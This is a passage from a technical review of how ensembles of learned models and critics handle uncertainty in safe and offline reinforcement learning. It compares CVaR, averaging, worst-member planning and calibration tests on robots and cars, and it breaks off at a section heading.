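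*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) deliberately combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so that one penalty discourages both unfamiliar and unpredictable actions. It applies CVaR to the pooled predictions for each next state. When the noise within each member is Gaussian with variance σ_A² and the members' means are Gaussian with variance σ_E², the penalty depends on σ_A² + σ_E². The same algebra applies to total costs if they are also Gaussian. For example, with a mean cost of 9, σ_E = 1, σ_A = 3 and α = 0.1, CVaR across members is 10.8 and pooled CVaR is 14.5. If more data eliminated the disagreement between members, pooled CVaR would fall only to 14.3, so no amount of data would bring it within a budget of 12.

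*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) also applies CVaR to pooled predictions, using critics that each predict a distribution of future returns for a small off-road car. The paper proves that the CVaR of the pooled distribution is at least as pessimistic as the average of the members' own CVaRs, and calls the difference the ensemble CVaR gap. The gap is zero when the members predict identical distributions, as in the example with costs of 5 and 65. Reporting the gap next to the pooled value would help a designer see how much of the pessimism comes from disagreement between members.

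Rigter (2022) notes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that taking the worst expected cost over a set of models guards against epistemic uncertainty but is neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty. He considers this natural when the policy will run many times, because good and bad runs then average out.

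## Algorithms that average over all members or over the worst fraction

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data alone, and most of its algorithms discourage actions on which the ensemble members disagree. Ni and colleagues argue that this caution can do more harm than good. They treat the ensemble members as posterior samples. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, gives 100 networks equal weight and trains a policy to maximise the average reward across them, with no penalty for disagreement. The policy also has a memory, so it can infer during a run which of the plausible environments it is in.

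### An arm that no one has tried

Ni and colleagues explain the idea with a two-armed bandit, a task in which the agent chooses 100 times between two options, or arms. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, and the recorded data contain only pulls of arm 0. The outputs of networks trained on these data differ roughly ten times as much for arm 1 as for arm 0.

A cautious algorithm subtracts λU(a) from the predicted reward of arm a, where U(a) measures how much the ensemble members disagree about that reward. If λ is large enough, the agent pulls arm 0 forever, regardless of the reward arm 1 would have given. An agent trained on the average over the members tries arm 1, remembers the rewards and settles on the better arm.

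Suppose ten pulls are enough to find out which arm is better. If arm 1 gives a reward 90% of the time, the exploring agent collects about 90 and the cautious one 50. If arm 1 gives a reward 10% of the time, the exploring agent collects 46, with 1 from the trial and 45 from arm 0. Exploring gains 40 in the first case and loses only 4 in the second, because the agent can switch to arm 0 after ten pulls.

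### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

Larger tasks bring another problem. Critics tend to overestimate the value of actions outside the data, and a penalty normally offsets this. NEUBAY uses long rollouts instead. It trains the critic towards the target

r_1 + γr_2 + … + γ^{H−1}r_H + γ^H Q,

where H is the length of the rollout, Q is the critic's own estimate at the end of it, and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, the factor γ^H in front of the critic's estimate is 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. In a long rollout, most of the target therefore comes from rewards that the model predicts, and these turned out to be less biased than the critic.

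Each rollout uses one member throughout, as the posterior reading requires, and stops when the members' disagreement exceeds the highest value in the recorded data. In almost all tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. Lowering the cut-off to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data shortened the rollouts, and scores fell almost to zero on 16 datasets.

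So NEUBAY still uses disagreement between members, but to decide when to stop a rollout. Beyond that point, it uses the critic's estimate rather than assuming a bad outcome. If a designer estimated cost in the same way, they would depend on the critic where the members disagree most.

### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from simulated robots that run, handle objects or navigate mazes. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. NEUBAY set a new best average on seven datasets, and three of those improvements were statistically significant.

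NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the quality and variety of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage of states and actions, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. On average, the best conservative methods outscored NEUBAY by 83.6 to 80.1 on one set of running and hopping tasks (D4RL) and by 73.3 to 64.7 on another (NeoRL). In the mazes, the best conservative method that also learns a dynamics model scored 64.9 against NEUBAY's 28.8.

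The table shows how NEUBAY's average score changed with its settings. The last two columns leave out tasks on which it scored about zero.

| Setting | D4RL running and hopping | NeoRL running and hopping | Robotic arm | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 members, no penalty, memory | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 20 members | 71.6 | 60.3 | 30.0 | 33.2 |
| 5 members | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| Moderate penalty (λ = 0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
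| Heavy penalty (λ = 5) | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

Five members did clearly worse than 100, but the other settings had been tuned for the larger ensemble, which favours it in the comparison. Removing the memory was disastrous in the mazes, but it lowered scores by only about four points on the D4RL running tasks and slightly improved them on NeoRL. These results are more surprising, because removing the memory should hurt everywhere if the advantage came mainly from adapting during a run, as in the bandit.

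The averages also hide large gains from caution on some tasks. On one hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. However, the tasks that benefited most each needed a different λ.

### The missing cost limit

These benchmarks measure reward and impose no safety limit. A robot that falls over loses the rest of its reward for that episode, then starts the next one undamaged. Exploration therefore risks little, as it did in the bandit.

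Suppose instead that the race car could take an unfamiliar line through a bend. In half of the posterior the line is harmless, and in the other half the first attempt causes a crash with a cost of 20. A policy that tries the line once and remembers the result has an average expected cost of 10, which is within a budget of 15, but it exceeds the budget in half of the plausible worlds. Its memory prevents a second crash, but the first is enough to exceed the budget. The problem comes from averaging over members, since a designer could also require a policy with memory to stay within budget under every member.

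Tuning raises a similar difficulty, because Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by running the trained policies in the true environment. This is common practice in the field, but on a real car it would mean testing policies that no one had yet shown to be safe. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety matters. Their results support averaging as a way to earn reward from poor data, but their experiments don't test whether the share of members over budget is a good estimate of the probability of exceeding it.

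### Unequal weights

Two other methods from 2026 also start from a Bayesian view but weight the members unequally. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* introduces PSPO, which gives each of ten networks a weight proportional to exp(−βF_m). F_m is the average squared difference between the critic's value estimates and the values that member m implies, and β sets how strongly this difference affects the weight. Bayes' rule would instead weight the members by how well they explain the recorded transitions. If the critic overestimates values, PSPO can give more weight to members that overestimate them in the same way.

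The weights can also become very uneven. The paper measures this with an effective number of members, which is 10 when all the weights are equal. At the recommended β, this number was between 1.3 and 2.0 on the three datasets from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The ensemble then behaves almost like a single model, so it provides little information about the tail of a posterior.

PSPO is still cautious, although the paper describes it as free of pessimism, because a penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour recorded in the data. Removing this penalty lowered scores by between 5% and 79%. Even with the penalty, predicted returns were consistently higher than real ones. This did little harm to the scores, but if cost estimates had the same optimistic bias, policies that exceed the cost budget would be accepted.

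The second method, PhyB, is explicitly pessimistic. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, use ten networks to predict the value of the next state. At each state and action, they discard the five highest predictions and average the rest with weights proportional to exp(−q/0.33), where q is the predicted value. If one remaining network's prediction is 1 lower than another's, it gets about 21 times as much weight.

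PhyB and PSPO both averaged about 91 on the same 18 datasets, against 88.2 for the strongest earlier method in their comparisons. But PhyB would have scored higher on some of them with less pessimism. On three datasets that included expert behaviour, it scored highest when it used five networks and discarded none.

Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on how far, on average, the predicted return can exceed the real one. The proof assumes that the real dynamics f* are very likely to be among the sampled networks. They consider this easy to satisfy, but a finite list of trained networks almost never contains f*. Although the method is called Bayesian, this guarantee depends on the least plausible version of the set reading, in which one of the networks matches the real dynamics exactly.

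### CVaR at every simulated step

Training on the worst fraction of sampled models goes back at least to EPOpt, an algorithm that Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues introduced in 2017. The policy learns only from the sampled models on which it performs worst, so high rewards on the other models can't make up for failures on these.

Rigter and colleagues' algorithm, 1R2R, selects among candidate next states at each simulated step instead of among whole models. It trains seven networks and keeps the five that predict held-out data best. At each step, it draws ten candidates from the five networks' pooled predictions, ranks them by value, and picks the next state at random from the worst fraction α. With α = 0.5, it picks from the five worst candidates, and with α = 0.9, it excludes only the best one.

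A mild value of α can have a severe effect when it applies at every step. At α = 0.9, the reweighting can make each transition up to 1/0.9 times as likely, so over 100 steps it can make a trajectory up to about 38,000 times as likely. Half of the training data are real transitions, which weakens the effect. Still, this α is neither a fraction of runs nor a fraction of models, and a designer can't translate a tolerated risk of 10% into a value for it.

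Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that risk applied step by step is hard to interpret. They therefore scored policies on tasks with random outcomes by the average total reward in the worst 10% of runs. They chose α from 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 by testing in the true environment, and the mildest value, 0.9, performed best on 15 of 26 datasets.

In one task, the agent must exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. 1R2R scored 64.0 on the worst 10% of runs and 78.8 on average. Without the reweighting, the figures were 31.4 and 99.7, so the reweighting roughly doubled the reward in bad runs but lowered the average by about a fifth.

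A version with only one network scored 61.3 and 80.1, almost the same as the full algorithm. So most of the protection came from avoiding the randomness of the exchange rate, and disagreement between members contributed little. The ensemble mattered more on robot tasks without random disturbances, which were scored by average reward. On some of those datasets, training with a single network became unstable.

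Keeping 15 networks instead of 5 didn't help. On six datasets from a walking robot exposed to random pushes, the score for the worst runs dropped from 19.4 to 4.1 on one and fell slightly or stayed about the same on the other five. NEUBAY did improve with more networks, possibly because its rollouts are much longer, so errors in the approximate posterior have more time to build up.

Rigter and colleagues treat the five networks as an approximate posterior, but their experiments can't test whether the networks are one. They ran each policy in a single true environment, so its worst 10% of runs reflect bad luck within that environment. Testing the weight given to each network would require many different true environments, to see how often the bad ones occur.

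### Distributional critics on a fast car

Stachowicz and Levine ran the test of CVaR that comes closest to a safety experiment, counting crashes while a car learned to drive. Their algorithm, RACER, has no dynamics model and trains the policy to maximise the CVaR of an equal mixture of its critics' predicted reward distributions. It also starts with a low speed limit and raises it only as far as the same CVaR estimate supports.

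In a simulated rollover, only one critic's predictions reflected the danger just before the car tipped over. The mean of the mixture stayed high, but its CVaR fell sharply. One critic's effect on CVaR depends on the size of the ensemble. If one of five critics gives a crash a probability of 50% and the others give it none, the crash has a probability of 10% in the mixture and fills the whole tail at α = 0.1. With 20 critics, its probability is 2.5%, and it fills only a quarter of that tail. The number of critics is therefore part of the safety setting, but the paper's detailed settings are given only on a website.

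During training on a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER failed twice and a standard algorithm failed four times. Two of the standard algorithm's failures happened above 2 m/s, but none of RACER's did. RACER also reached a higher average speed (3.32 m/s instead of 2.92). The failure counts are very small. If both algorithms were equally likely to fail, a split at least as favourable to RACER as two to four would occur by chance about a third of the time.

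The simulations provide much stronger evidence. Stachowicz and Levine trained each version five times for 250,000 steps and counted the rollovers:

| Version | Flat ground | Bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 287 | 363 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 |
| RACER without the gradual speed limit | 108 | 152 |
| Full RACER | 69 | 100 |

Accounting for epistemic uncertainty thus prevented around 40% of the rollovers that still occurred without it. The full method combines the ensemble with a training term that makes the critics less certain about actions beyond the speed limit, so the table doesn't show their separate effects.

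The car did best in simulation at around α = 0.1 (0.9 in the paper, which uses 1 − α), where it was both faster and safer than with an ordinary average. Its performance dropped sharply at α = 0.05 or below.

Stachowicz and Levine treat the mixture as a distribution that represents epistemic uncertainty in the critics' estimates. This is close to the posterior reading, but they don't claim that the mixture's probabilities are correct. They say that they aim to reduce failures and that RACER doesn't provide a true safety constraint. Even 69 rollovers would be far too many for a full-sized vehicle.

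### CVaR over a set of distributions

All these versions of CVaR apply the same α whether there are three relevant observations or three thousand. The credal method of Löhr and colleagues, which minimises the tail loss under the worst plausible distribution, adds a form of caution that depends on the amount of evidence. It uses one network, and compares a new input with the training examples that the network represents in a similar way. From these, it estimates the probabilities p̂ of the possible outcomes. The credal set then contains every distribution p for which

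KL(p̂, p) ≤ ln(1/ρ) / e(x),

where e(x) is roughly the number of similar examples and ρ is the plausibility setting, with smaller values giving a larger set.

Suppose the estimated probability of a crash is 2% and ρ is 0.05. With 100 similar examples, the set includes crash probabilities of up to about 7.5%. With three, it includes probabilities of up to 67%. CVaR at α = 0.1, applied to the estimate alone, could raise the probability to 20% in both cases, which is more cautious than the set with 100 examples but much less cautious than the set with three.

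This is close to the set reading, although the set contains distributions over outcomes instead of dynamics. Löhr and colleagues report that the method avoided catastrophic decisions in classification and reinforcement learning, with little loss of average performance. Its protection depends on which inputs the network represents as similar. If the network represents a wet bend in nearly the same way as a dry one, e(x) will be large and the set will be too narrow.

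## Algorithms that plan for the worst member

Averages and most forms of CVaR let members that predict safety partly offset one that predicts danger. An algorithm that plans for the worst member uses the most pessimistic prediction, whatever the other members predict. Designers have applied this rule to whole policies, single steps of a plan, cost estimates and individual actions, but their code is often less pessimistic than the worst case in the theory.

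### Where the pessimism enters

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, apply it to each step of a plan. Their robot moves through Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, and incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which it enters a hazard zone or touches a vase. The planner draws 500 sequences of actions, simulates each one in four or five networks, and computes its cost as

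Σ_t β^t max_m c(x^m_{t+1}),

where x^m is the state that member m predicts. Rewards are averaged over the members. The planner keeps the 12 most rewarding sequences that satisfy the constraint, draws new ones near them, and repeats this up to eight times. If no sequence qualifies, it keeps the 12 with the lowest cost.

Taking the maximum at every step accepts the same plans as using the worst member's total, because the stated constraint allows no violations and a plan has zero cost under one rule exactly when it has zero cost under the other. The rules differ only in how they rank plans when none is acceptable. For example, if four members each predict one collision at a different step, every member's total is 1, but the per-step rule counts 4 before discounting. The ranking also gives little weight to late collisions. With β = 0.4, a collision at the eighth and last step counts about 0.16%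 as much as one at the first. Taking the maximum does not protect against errors in the cost model, because a single classifier decides which predicted states are violations.

World-model methods look for a whole model in which the policy is costly. LAMBDA, the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, pairs an optimistic reward estimate with a pessimistic cost estimate, so the two can come from different models. In practice, LAMBDA and ActSafe replace the worst case over all plausible models with the worst of a few sampled ones, and Vignola and colleagues point out that such heuristics lose the original guarantees. This approximation can underestimate the worst-case cost, because the sample may miss the costliest model. ActSafe's Gaussian process version also redraws the prediction at every step, which lets persistent errors average out.

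*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer et al., 2024) presents a method that corrects a learning agent's actions before the system executes them. The method combines an ensemble with tube-based model predictive control, which plans ahead and surrounds the planned trajectory with a tube, a region meant to contain the real states despite model error. It needs only offline data from a safe controller, and the paper reports far fewer violations than with comparable learning methods. But the tube protects the system only if it is wide enough, which depends on how well the ensemble represents its own errors.

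Wendl and colleagues avoid the search for a worst model by adding a surcharge to the cost. Their algorithm, SOOPER, has a cautious prior policy that it assumes to be safe, and a second policy that explores. Before each exploratory action a, it estimates

Q(x, a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( c(x_t, a_t) + λ‖σ(x_t, a_t)‖ ) ],

which is the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy in the mean model, with a surcharge for the members' disagreement σ. If the cost so far plus this estimate reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over. Suppose the race car has used 6 of its budget of 15, and the mean model predicts a further cost of 4. Ignoring discounting, a surcharge of 3 gives 13 and the exploration continues, but a surcharge of 6 gives 16 and the prior policy takes over. The 6 already spent is a measured cost, so this part of the check doesn't depend on the model.

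The surcharge is a proven upper bound only if λ is very large. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, γ = 0.99, four state coordinates, β = 4.3 and noise of 0.1, the theorem's formula gives a λ of about 12,800. A disagreement of 0.001 at a single step would then add almost 13 to the predicted cost. In the experiments, λ is an adjustable setting, so the surcharge is no longer a proven upper bound.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, take the maximum over cost critics. They start with a frozen policy that adapts to a new task by using the record of its earlier episodes, without changing its weights. Their shield, a filter on the policy's actions, computes a margin for each candidate action:

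b(x, a) = B − max_i Q_i(x, a),

where B is the remaining budget and the Q_i are four critics. If the margin is negative, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e^b. Suppose the remaining budget is 10. An action with predicted costs of 6, 7, 8 and 9 keeps its full weight, while one with costs of 6, 7, 8 and 13 keeps only 5% of it. A shield that used the mean critic would treat both actions as affordable.

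The deployed shield is more permissive than this formula because it first multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task. With a factor of 1.5, the budget in the example becomes 15, and the second action also keeps its full weight. The multiplier can therefore cancel much of the caution that the maximum adds. The four critics are not tied to separate dynamics models, so their agreement is weak evidence that the dynamics are right.

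### Fewer violations, with several possible causes

Liu and colleagues compared their planner with two others that used the same learned models. The table gives the number of violations during the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Ordinary cross-entropy | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, harder | 231 | 746 | 601 |
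| Car, easier | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, harder | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The reduction is large, but the planners differ in more than their use of the ensemble. The robust planner discards sequences that violate the constraint before it ranks the rest by reward, while the other two subtract a penalty from the reward. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement over ordinary cross-entropy to this difference. Near a hazard, most sampled sequences are unsafe, and a planner that fits its next samples to a mixture of safe and unsafe ones drifts towards the hazard. This explanation would apply equally to a single network. Isolating the effect of the worst member would require comparing the robust planner with one that discards sequences by their average cost across the ensemble.

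Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks with five seeds each. They trained the prior policies on altered dynamics, such as a pole of the wrong length, and then continued learning on the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks and on the real race car, where it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward.

These results depend heavily on the prior policy. In another test, Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the prior policies had been trained without any. The costs stayed within the limit, which they attribute to the prior policies being conservative enough. A good fallback policy can keep a system safe even if the ensemble is poor, provided the system switches to it in time.

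The more direct evidence for pessimism comes from varying λ on the cartpole swing-up task. Larger values made SOOPER satisfy the constraint more consistently, while smaller values gave it more reward. Raising λ therefore had the intended effect, at least on this task.

### Constraining every member or only the mean

Vignola and colleagues provide the closest test of the worst-member rule, because they ran their algorithm both with the limit applied to every sampled model and with it applied only to the mean. They compared the two versions using Gaussian processes, networks in simulation, and networks on the real car.

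The Gaussian process tests used the two swing-up tasks described earlier, on which constraining only the mean led to violations. The pendulum's cost was its angular speed, with a budget of 6, and the cart's cost was its distance from the centre, with a budget of 1.5. The cart's model started with some offline data and the pendulum's with none. Constraining all 30 sampled models kept both systems within budget throughout training, with nearly optimal rewards.

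This baseline computes the cost under the mean dynamics, so it discards the disagreement between ensemble members before computing any cost, just as feeding back the mean in a rollout does. Its failure therefore doesn't show that averaging the cost over posterior samples would fail.

The version with all 30 models does not enforce a strict limit either. Leaving out a term for exploration, its planner maximises

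J_r(π, μ) − λ_c Σ_m max( J_c(π, f_m) − d + Δ, 0 ),

where μ is the mean model, λ_c is a fixed penalty and Δ is the safety margin. Suppose five models predict costs of 9, 11, 12, 13 and 22, the budget is 15 and the margin is zero. The penalty is 7λ_c, so the planner will still choose this plan if it earns enough extra reward. The sum also penalises a small overrun in many models more than a similar one in a single model. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models to match ActSafe's computation, not because their theorem gives that number, and found that a smaller margin than ActSafe's was enough.

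The simulated benchmarks are a fairer comparison, because there the mean version averages the cost critic's predictions over the five networks. The tasks were reaching a goal among hazards, driving a race car, balancing a pole on a cart, and controlling a humanoid and a four-legged robot. For each task, Vignola and colleagues took a dataset from a suboptimal and possibly unsafe policy, trained on it offline with five seeds, and continued each run online with five more. Constraining every network kept all 25 runs per task within the cost limit. The mean version earned similar rewards but stayed within the limit less consistently. MBPO, the algorithm they built on, does not estimate costs pessimistically and exceeded the limit on some tasks.

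All 25 runs start from the same dataset, and each group of five shares an offline model, so the runs are not independent tests. If they were, 25 runs without a violation would show with 95% confidence that at most 11% of such runs exceed the budget. If the runs within each group always had the same outcome, there would be only five independent results, and the upper limit would be 45%. Even then, a gap in the shared dataset could affect every run.

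On the real car, the 25,000 prior transitions are about ten minutes of driving. The joint constraint again kept costs lower than the mean version did, and the policy still improved on the prior one. The reported costs are averages over three seeds, which can hide a high-cost episode in one of them. Even three runs that never exceeded the budget would be compatible with a 63% chance of a violation per run, by the same calculation.

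The sweep over ensemble size on the cart task also used 25 runs, and larger ensembles stayed further below the limit. The worst-member rule would produce this pattern even if none of the extra networks were closer to f*, so the sweep shows how ensemble size affects caution but not whether it improves coverage.

### Other explanations for the safe runs

The difference in cost on the real car is good evidence that the joint constraint helped, but several factors other than coverage could have kept the runs within budget.

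One is the prior data. The car's first online policies came from a model trained on a safe policy's driving, so the algorithm could begin with behaviour the data already supported. Wendl and colleagues also started from 25,000 real transitions in one of their experiments on this car. They too stayed within the limit, but used a cost surcharge and a fallback policy instead of a separate constraint for each member. The budget may also have helped, since it permits light contact with the tyres. Even if a model misjudged how the car slides, the resulting policy could still keep its total collision cost below 15.

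The joint constraint also creates slack that doesn't depend on coverage. If the highest of the five predictions must stay below 15, the average may have to be around 10, which leaves room for an underestimate. A designer could get similar room by constraining the mean and lowering the budget from 15 to 10, but Vignola and colleagues didn't test this. If that approach were equally safe and earned as much reward, general caution would explain the result, and the differences between members would add little. If the joint constraint did better, this would suggest that those differences help identify risky policies.

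The most direct check would be to compare the measured cost of each policy with the five costs predicted for it. If the measured cost were often higher than all five predictions but still below 15, the policies would be safe even though the ensemble was too optimistic. The reported learning curves don't show whether this happened or whether the highest prediction was reliably high enough.

### Does the maximum correct the critics?

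Kwon and colleagues checked whether a critic's estimate at each step was at least as high as the cost of that step plus the critic's discounted estimate for the predicted next state, assuming the lowest-cost candidate action there. They did this on 50 tasks per environment, using both the mean and the maximum of the four critics. In the table, the shortfall is the average amount by which the estimate was too low, counting steps that passed as zero. Its units differ between tasks, so it can be compared only within a row.

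| Task | Steps passed, mean | Steps passed, maximum | Shortfall, mean | Shortfall, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169 | 67.2 |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Car | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.09 | 0.72 |

Taking the maximum helped on three tasks, with a very large effect on the car, and slightly hurt on the other two. It can hurt because it raises the estimate for the next state as well as the current one. Suppose the mean estimate is 10 now and 9 at the next state, and the step costs 1. Ignoring the discount, the check passes exactly. If the maximum is 11 now and 12 at the next state, the current estimate should be at least 13 and falls short by 2. Pessimism can therefore make a critic less consistent when its members disagree more about the next state than about the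 current one.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee that the estimate covers the real cost, since the shield may choose a higher-cost action at the next step than the check assumes. Kwon and colleagues also collected all the trajectories with the shield that uses the maximum, so the comparison shows how the two estimates behave on the same data, but not how many violations a shield based on the mean would have caused.

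### The price in reward

The shield's clearest loss came on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. It cut the average cost per episode from 1.84 to 0.35, but also cut the average reward by 39%, from 253 to 154. The budgets in this test ranged from 0 to 5 and averaged about 2.5, so some of this extra caution was probably unnecessary. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the loss may come from errors in the learned dynamics, which were about five times as large on HalfCheetah as on the next-worst task. But the shield doesn't use the dynamics model when it chooses actions, so any effect of these errors must be indirect, for example through the representation that the critics share with that model.

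When Kwon and colleagues made the filter stricter, removing every action with a negative margin instead of reducing its weight, both reward and cost increased on HalfCheetah. A small error in the critics can move an action across the threshold, and if no action passes, the filter chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost.

On the other four tasks, the shield increased the reward. In the grid world with a budget near 1, the total reward over all episodes rose from less than 10 to more than 40, because the unshielded policy was too cautious to use its budget. Checking actions against the remaining budget can therefore allow less cautious behaviour as well as prevent unsafe actions. Some of the gain may have come from the additional training objectives that Kwon and colleagues used with the shield.

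Pessimism can also delay finding the best policy, because that policy may fail the worst-case test until the agent has enough data to show that it is safe. ActSafe begins with episodes of pure exploration, in which it ignores the reward. Vignola and colleagues instead require the total predicted uncertainty of the states each policy visits to reach a minimum, and drop this requirement when no safe policy can meet it. On the pendulum, their method reached a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first. But when the minimum was too high, the algorithm dropped the requirement early and then behaved much as it would have without it.

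## Measuring whether the ensemble covers the true model error

Comparing the members' predictions with trajectories that none of them trained on tests the ensemble more directly than checking whether a run stays within budget. A run can stay within budget even if the ensemble is wrong about the dynamics. If the real system often ends up much further from the prediction than the members' disagreement suggests, the ensemble is a poor basis for a safety claim, whether its members are treated as posterior samples or as an uncertainty set.

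### Testing on whole trajectories

The designer holds out complete trajectories for testing. Splitting single transitions at random would make the test too easy, because a test state's neighbours, a fraction of a second away, would be in the training set. The ensemble starts from the first state of each held-out trajectory and predicts the later states from the recorded actions and its own earlier predictions. The designer compares the prediction error with the disagreement between ensemble members after 1, 10, 100 and more steps. The long horizons matter because a cost limit applies to a whole episode.

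The sample size is the number of non-overlapping trajectories, not the number of predictions. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a learned simulator of a walking robot on ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds, each long enough for only two separate trajectories of 400 steps. Starting a test at every time step would produce thousands more trajectories, but they would mostly repeat the same data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes an early analysis in which 3,200 overlapping trajectories came from only four independent ones. The worst 5%, all from two short stretches of the recording, accounted for 92.6% of the total error.

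Four trajectories provide little evidence for comparing ensembles. Even if one ensemble beats another on all four, the exact two-sided p-value is 1/8. Predictions within a trajectory don't add independent evidence, and *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (2026) makes the same point about the values of a single predicted function. The coordinates of the state are also correlated, because the angle, speed and torque of a joint change together. In one of Singh's early analyses, treating the robot's 45 coordinates as independent overstated the significance of a result by a factor of about 10¹³.

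If the task has a cost limit, the designer can also add up the cost along each held-out trajectory and compare it with each member's prediction for the same actions. Each prediction should come from one simulated run that includes the member's noise, because the recorded cost also comes from a single noisy run. If the ensemble has five members and the real dynamics are exchangeable with them, the recorded cost should exceed all five predictions about one time in six. A much higher share is a warning sign but not a formal test, because the same five members are used for every trajectory.

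### Ranking and scale

Let e be the error in one coordinate, meaning the recorded value minus the ensemble's mean prediction, and let σ be the standard deviation of the members' predictions. Three measures are useful:

- Coverage at ±1σ is the share of predictions for which |e| ≤ σ, and coverage at ±2σ is the share for which |e| ≤ 2σ. For Gaussian errors with the correct σ, these are 68% and 95%.
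- The error-to-spread ratio is the average of |e| divided by the average of σ. It is 0.80 for Gaussian errors with the correct σ.
- Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the predictions by σ with their order by |e|. It is +1 if the orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose four predictions have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Spreads | Rank correlation | Error-to-spread ratio | Coverage at ±1σ |
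|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | +1 | 10 | 0% |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined, no ranking | 0.83 | 75% |

Spreads of 0.1 to 0.4 rank the errors correctly but are far too small, whereas a constant spread of 3 is about the right size but doesn't show where the errors are large. An algorithm that uses disagreement only to decide when to stop a rollout mainly needs the ranking to be correct, but one that builds an uncertainty band of ±βσ also needs the scale to be correct.

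Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Pinball Loss* that predictions can be calibrated on average even if they ignore the input, so an estimate with good average coverage can still be useless. Conditional coverage, which must hold at every individual input, is stricter, but checking it is typically impossible with finite data unless one makes further assumptions. The designer can still compute coverage separately for chosen groups of inputs, such as fast bends.

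The error-to-spread ratio has a similar weakness. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues, 2026) notes that matching the spread to the size of the errors does not guarantee reliable intervals. For example, if σ is 1 for ten predictions, nine errors of 0.1 and one of 7.1 give a ratio of 0.80, which looks perfect even though the large error could be the one that causes a crash.

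The 68% and 95% targets also require σ to be known exactly, but five members give only a rough estimate of it. If the posterior reading is exactly right, so that the true value and the five predictions are independent draws from one Gaussian, coverage is only 54% at ±1σ and 82% at ±2σ. These figures rise to 59% and 86% if the variance is computed by dividing by M − 1 instead of M. Coverage of 57% at ±1σ from a five-member ensemble is therefore not evidence against the posterior reading, although the intervals are still too narrow to serve as 68% intervals.

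### Separating noise from model error

A recorded next state includes the disturbance w, but the members' disagreement is supposed to cover only the error in predicting f*. Testing the disagreement against recorded states can therefore make it look too small even when it is correct. Suppose the model error and the disturbance have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, and the disagreement is correctly 0.1. The root-mean-square difference between the recorded states and the prediction is then 0.32, and only 25% of the states fall within 0.1 of the prediction.

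Adding the predicted noise to the intervals can hide the opposite problem, an ensemble that understates its model error. If the members in this example agreed completely but each correctly predicted noise of 0.3, their intervals would contain 66% of the recorded states. That is close to the nominal 68%, even though the spread between members would reflect none of the model error of 0.1. That error may matter a lot over a long rollout, where a persistent error adds up faster than noise.

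In a simulator, the designer can switch off the noise, or repeat the same action from the same state and average the results. On a real car, the designer usually estimates the noise variance and subtracts it from the mean squared error. In the example, this gives 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. But a 10% error in the estimated noise variance would change the result to 0.001 or 0.019.

One of the better results for ensembles includes predicted noise in the uncertainty estimate, which affects how we should read it. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes* (Young and Keshav, 2026) trained five networks to predict forest biomass from satellite data. With predicted noise included, coverage was 71.4% at ±1σ and 90.5% at ±2σ. A second ensemble, trained on squared error, had only the disagreement between its networks as an uncertainty estimate, and its coverage was 41.8%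 and 69.8%.

Young and Keshav scored both ensembles against satellite-based estimates that contain errors of their own, so the lower figures don't show how well ensemble disagreement covers the error in the underlying relationship. The higher figures are close to nominal coverage at ±1σ but fall below it at ±2σ, and a safety claim depends more on the tails.

### The Robotic World Model audit

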